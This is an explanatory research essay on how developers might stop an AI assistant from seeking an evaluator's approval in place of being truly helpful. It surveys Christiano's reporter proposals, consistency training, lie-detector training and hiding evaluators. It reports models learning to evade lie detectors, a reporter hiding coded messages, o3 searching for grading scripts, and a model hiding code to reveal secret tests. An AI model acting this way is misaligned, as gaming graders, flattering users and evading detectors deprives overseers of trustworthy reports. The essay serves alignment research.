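Evidence from inside a model doesn't always match what its reasoning reveals. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in three open models. When the models looked for security flaws in code, probes and experiments that removed parts of their internal activity suggested that some of this activity influenced the answers. Yet a monitor reading their reasoning, even with the correct answer to refer to, did no better than one that always made the most common guess. When the models answered factual questions with a hint from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

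In the ideal experiment on the code-checking assistant, researchers would find one internal signal for "this code is wrong" and another for "the engineer will object", then test the assistant on programs with flaws that the engineer misses. If the assistant calls such a program correct but reports the flaw when researchers suppress the engineer signal, that would be strong evidence that it is trying to please. If it reports the flaw from the start, still reports it without the engineer signal, and stops reporting it without the code signal, the evidence favours the view that it is trying to help. If both interventions change the answer, or both merely make the assistant worse at its job, the result supports neither explanation.

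Finding the two signals is the hard part, because on all the training code the engineer objects exactly when the code is wrong. A probe trained on those programs could be detecting either signal and would be equally accurate either way. To separate the signals, researchers need programs that the engineer would misjudge and someone else who knows whether those programs are correct.

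## Changing the training so that helping and pleasing score differently

If developers have programs that the engineer would misjudge, and someone who knows the right answers, they can train on those programs as well as test with them. Approval and helpfulness would then no longer agree in every training situation, which is one of the conditions that keep the two motives level. Developers can also attack two other conditions. One is that the score depends only on the model's answer and not on how the model reached it. The other is that a model that wants approval can work out what the evaluator approves of. (Midtraining leaves all three in place and changes the model before the scoring starts.)

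### Adding programs that the engineer would misjudge

In 2021 Christiano described a scheme with two ways of labelling training data. In the *simple* process, a person answers the question. In the *complex* process, developers collect recordings, other people's answers and advice from AI models, then try their best to find the right answer. Most of the training data consists of cases the simple process gets right. The developers add a smaller set, perhaps a tenth as large, where the simple process goes wrong and the complex one catches the mistake.

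For the code-checking assistant, the engineer is the simple process. The complex process could be a panel that runs each program thousands of times, reads later crash reports and includes the colleague who planted the flaws. Suppose the developers start with 10,000 programs that the engineer judges correctly and add 1,000 that she would misjudge, with the panel supplying the right answers:

| What the assistant does | Score on the 10,000 | Score on the 1,000 | Total |
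|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what it finds | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Predicts the engineer | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Predicts the panel | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |

The assistant now loses 1,000 points if it predicts the engineer's judgments, but none if it predicts the panel's. The developers can't add programs that the panel misjudges unless they find someone better to score them, and the assistant could then learn to predict that person instead.

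Christiano hoped that simplicity would decide between answering honestly and predicting the panel. To his figures of 1,000 bits for predicting a person and 10,000 for answering honestly, he added 2,000 for predicting the complex process. A bias towards simplicity would therefore favour predicting the panel over answering honestly. His remedy was to have the model produce two answers, an honest one and a prediction of the engineer's, and to require them to agree on the programs she judges correctly. If her verdicts match honest answers on thousands of programs, she must be using words like "bug" correctly. The honest rule therefore already contains much of what the model needs to know about how she talks. If this saves 10,000 bits, the costs are:

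honest answers, with predictions of the engineer: 10,000 + 1,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 bits

predictions of the panel: 2,000 bits

Honesty then has a 1,000-bit advantage. Christiano called his assumptions "somewhat-heroic", and a follow-up to his proposal, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, found many problems with them. For example, one variant requires the two answers to agree only on questions that the person should understand. A model can satisfy this by representing the person as understanding nothing, so the requirement never applies. The post calls this "basically fatal" to that variant. Even if the requirement worked, it would only bring honesty level with predicting the engineer, so the developers would still need the panel's cases to give honesty the advantage.

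Christiano and colleagues later considered the limits of using better evaluators in the SmartVault. One person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person who is watching, and the operator supplies the answers used for scoring. If a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software, the operator might exploit one that the observer doesn't check, so the observer finds nothing wrong. A reporter that predicts the observer's conclusion now loses points. But a reporter that predicts what a person would conclude after checking all hundred doesn't, and it will still be wrong when the vault's AI exploits something that no person understands. AI assistants could teach the evaluators more, but this might take far more computing power than training the vault's AI did, because learning to explain something can take more computation than learning to predict it.

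Predicting the panel's judgment is harmless if the panel would be right about every program the assistant encounters in use. Otherwise, the danger is limited to flaws that the assistant finds and the panel would miss. Suppose the engineer misses 50 flaws in 1,000 new programs, and the panel would catch 48 of them. With a 25% chance of a pleasing motive and a cost of $1 million per flaw, the expected extra harm falls from $12.5 million to $500,000, although the motive hasn't changed.

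That calculation assumes that the assistant keeps predicting the panel. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts its grader will score well on added cases too, so training cannot penalise the strategy itself. The model may just learn what each grader rewards, and in which cases. If all the added programs handle payments, for instance, the assistant could learn to predict the panel on payment code and the engineer on everything else.

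Developers could try to prevent this by assigning programs to the panel at random, but then they have to keep the engineer's mistakes out of the data. Suppose the panel scores a share *f* of the programs whose flaws she misses, and she scores the rest. Reporting those flaws earns a point with probability *f*, and hiding them earns a point with probability 1 − *f*, so reporting them earns more on average only if the panel scores more than half of these programs.

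### Comparing answers across inputs

Developers can also score several answers together. Christiano and colleagues imagine two nearly identical scenes in the vault, with tampering that is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the first may be describing what a person would notice. Similarly, an assistant that reports a flaw in a tidy program but misses the same flaw in a cluttered one may be predicting what the engineer would notice. Developers can make these comparisons even with programs that nobody knows how to judge, because a mismatch is suspicious whichever answer is wrong.

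To pass, a reporter that predicts people would have to keep its answers about each scene consistent with its answers about every other scene that someone might compare with it. There are so many possible comparisons that answering honestly might take less computation.

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that works out which answers will look consistent to a person. They suspect this is always possible, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. Finding such answers might also take fairly little computation, since the amount depends mostly on how people think and not on how complicated the predictor is. They consider this argument far from conclusive, and think some check might still give honesty a large advantage.

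A simpler method, *consistency training*, trains a model to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt, which often differ only in whether the user suggests an answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) used it to make Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt users' beliefs. Matching the model's written answers across versions worked as well as matching its internal activity.

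But a model can learn to ignore suggestions without learning when they are wrong. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four such methods on two small models. All four made the models follow wrong suggestions less often. But on questions the models couldn't answer unaided, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, with a difference between −2 and +7 percentage points.

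That's a harsh standard, because a model that doesn't know the answer often can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one. Their other results are more worrying. Every suggestion in training came before the question, and when Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence. The trained models also still used the few network components that had carried suggestions to the answer before training. Resetting those components corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random components in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training seems to have taught the models to give less weight to a suggestion when it comes before the question.

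Consistency training can strengthen a habit of pleasing. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tried seven methods on 108 models they had trained to misbehave. One group had learned to confirm users' answers to problems about greatest common divisors. The users in that training data were always right, much like the never-mistaken evaluator, but the models later confirmed wrong answers too. Depending on the method, consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 12–42% of runs and more often made it worse. With two of the methods, it reduced cheating on tests in 80% of runs.

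Africa and Mani expect consistency training to suppress behaviour that changes easily with the prompt and to reinforce stable behaviour. Always agreeing with the user is very stable. This could explain why the method helped with Gemini, which nobody had trained specifically to agree, but not with models that already had the habit.

Other methods look for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together, without using any human answers. These methods tend to find whatever distinction is most prominent to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of maths solutions and added a character who agreed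 with a randomly chosen solution in each pair. Performance dropped, and none of the methods they tested worked reliably with distractions of this kind. Labelling programs by what the engineer would say is also consistent, so a search for consistency could find those labels instead of the true ones.

### Penalising how the model reaches its answer

Two models that give the same answers may compute them differently. Penalties on complexity and computation rely on this difference, and Christiano and colleagues proposed two penalties that are more specific.

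The first change penalizes the reporter for using late calculations, which the human simulator usually needs and the direct translator doesn't. Developers would let the reporter choose which of the predictor's calculations to read, then penalize it for all the computation needed to produce them. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation, or it could read only the earliest inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty. Even then, the penalty can favour the human simulator in cases like the robber who first tampers with the camera.

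The second penalty is for working with too many predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might determine whether the diamond is there by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, so it would produce gibberish if someone rearranged the variables. A human simulator needs only the video, so it would work with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. Developers could therefore add a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with.

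A human simulator can avoid this penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other, so that it works with only one. It may not have to memorise much, because even an enormous predictor can have a short description. A simulation of physics, for example, may track a huge number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

### What the prize entries added

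In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 main prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A proposal could win without solving the problem if it handled the counterexamples known so far. The organisers found new counterexamples to the winning ideas.

Some entrants wanted to detect the human simulator by how closely it resembles a model that predicts human behaviour, or by how easily it could be turned into one. The counterexample is a simulator with workings so scrambled that nobody can adapt it to another task. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, even the scrambled simulator could be simpler than a translator.

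The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help with this. But the reporter could also hide coded information in its answers to questions that people can't check. For example, its answers about the far side of the moon could encode something unrelated that the second AI needs.

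Another idea was to start with a predictor simple enough for honest translation to be the easiest option, then make the predictor more powerful in small steps and update the reporter each time. This resembles the common hope that a model trained to be honest early on will stay that way because doing so takes only small changes. The organisers object that a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of predicting the world. Translating that could take a large addition to the reporter, and simulating a person could then be easier. The reporter might end up honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

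Most of these counterexamples assume that predicting people is much simpler or faster than translating honestly. Where that isn't so, one of the penalties might still work.

### Training with a lie detector

Researchers have tested a more direct way to use a model's internal activity. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant's records show that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. The researchers trained a detector to recognise lies from a language model's internal activity, using 5% of the examples. They then used it to help score the rest:

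- A truthful answer was worth 1.
- A lie that the detector caught was worth −1.
- A lie that it missed was worth 2, to represent cheap evaluators who prefer a pleasant lie.

If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, the average score for a lie is 2(1 − *t*) − *t*, or 2 − 3*t*. Lying then scores higher than honesty only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. But even with a better detector, a model can raise its score by learning which lies the detector misses.

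Some models learned to evade the detector. Deception rates exceeded 85% in some runs that used a reinforcement learning method in which models try out their own answers. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when the researchers penalised the model heavily for moving away from its starting point. A method that trains models only on fixed pairs of answers kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

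Cundy and Gleave used the detector only to label existing answers, and it read the original model's activity. A model in training could therefore evade it only by writing different lies. If the detector scored the trained model's own activity, the model could also evade it by changing how it represents a lie, which is a practical version of the scrambled simulator.

Evasion should be less of a problem with a never-mistaken evaluator, because her feedback doesn't reward lying. But a lie detector wouldn't distinguish helping from pleasing on the programs she evaluates either, because both motives lead to true answers. The developers would need a detector for reliance on the engineer's opinion, and they would again need programs she misjudges to build it.

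Developers could also keep the detector out of training and use it only to choose between finished models. As an invented example, suppose a quarter of training runs produce a pleasing model, and the detector flags 90% of those and never flags a helping one. A model that passes then has only about a 3% chance of being a pleasing one. But if the training method always produces pleasing models, a developer who keeps trying will get one past the detector after about ten runs, and it will still be a pleasing model. Developers who select this way should therefore count how many models failed.

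### Keeping the evaluator out of sight

A model can't cater to an evaluator's weaknesses if it knows nothing about them, but the assistant can predict a never-mistaken evaluator's verdict just by checking the code. Hiding such an evaluator therefore doesn't make pleasing score worse in training.

Hiding the engineer from the assistant could still help later. Suppose the assistant finds a subtle flaw and knows only that she has always been right. Its best guess is that she will call the program incorrect, so it reports the flaw even if it only wants her approval.

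Keeping a capable model that ignorant is hard. Books and websites contain a lot of information about what engineers overlook, and removing the text about AI training would leave most of it. Models also look for information about their graders. Højmark and colleagues report that checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 opened grading scripts or searched for them in up to a third of runs on some tests. The evaluation organisation METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Even if the evaluator were perfectly hidden, each score would reveal something about it.

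A model may also think about a grader that nobody has mentioned. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports the impression that o3 reasoned about its grader or reward in almost every environment during training for its abilities.

Several entrants for the 2022 prizes proposed hiding information from the reporter. One idea was to remove random parts of its input, so that it couldn't determine whether a person would have seen some vital clue. But the reporter could still give a person's most likely answer. Another idea was to compress the predictor's state, keeping enough to answer questions but not enough to work out what a person would believe. The organisers replied that the most efficient compression might use a simulation of the person to discard everything that means nothing to people. They weren't sure this was computationally feasible, and thought compression would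 make things harder for a bad reporter.

An assistant that knows what engineers tend to overlook can warn them about it. Developers who removed that knowledge would make the assistant less useful, even if it had learned to help.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model with prompts that described how easily its evaluator was swayed. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether it was right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, a description the model hadn't seen during training. The model then agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine runs showed no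 such improvement.

This method asks a model that may want approval to imagine a better evaluator, so it doesn't replace pleasing with helping. The Alignment Research Center had discussed a similar idea. Developers would label each training case with the quality of its evaluator, then ask for a quality higher than any in training. The Center worried that the model would learn how each label arises in the training data, and would behave badly when given a label that could never have arisen there. The six successful runs show that models can sometimes extrapolate, at least on sums where the right answer is easy to find. No one has tested whether they can do so for flaws that no available evaluator would catch.

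| Remedy | Condition it attacks | What it rules out | What remains | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding cases that a stronger evaluator scores | Approval and helpfulness always agree | Predicting the weaker evaluator on those cases | Predicting the stronger one, or learning who scores what | Christiano's worked scheme, with many problems in its simplicity argument |
| Checking consistency across inputs | Each answer gets its score separately | Answers that clash in ways people can notice | Answers that only look consistent, and stable habits of pleasing | Less sycophancy in Gemini, but more in most of Africa and Mani's sycophantic models |
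| Penalising use of late calculations | Only the answer affects the score | Simulators that need the finished prediction | Cases where the model learns what people will believe before it learns the truth | Counterexamples on paper |
| Penalising reporters that work with many predictors | Only the answer affects the score | Simulators that need only the video | Simulators that refuse to work with other predictors | Counterexamples on paper |
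| Selecting on internal activity | Only the answer affects the score | Motives that the detector recognises | Models that evade the detector | Over 85% deception in some of Cundy and Gleave's runs, honest models in others |
| Hiding the evaluator | A pleasing model can work out what wins approval | Catering to weaknesses the model doesn't know about | What it already knows or can infer | Models search for graders and think about them unprompted |
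| Describing a stricter evaluator in use | The model expects its usual evaluator | Some catering to the usual evaluator's weaknesses | A pleasing motive, and evaluators the model can't imagine correctly | Six of nine runs succeeded on simple sums for Harris and colleagues |
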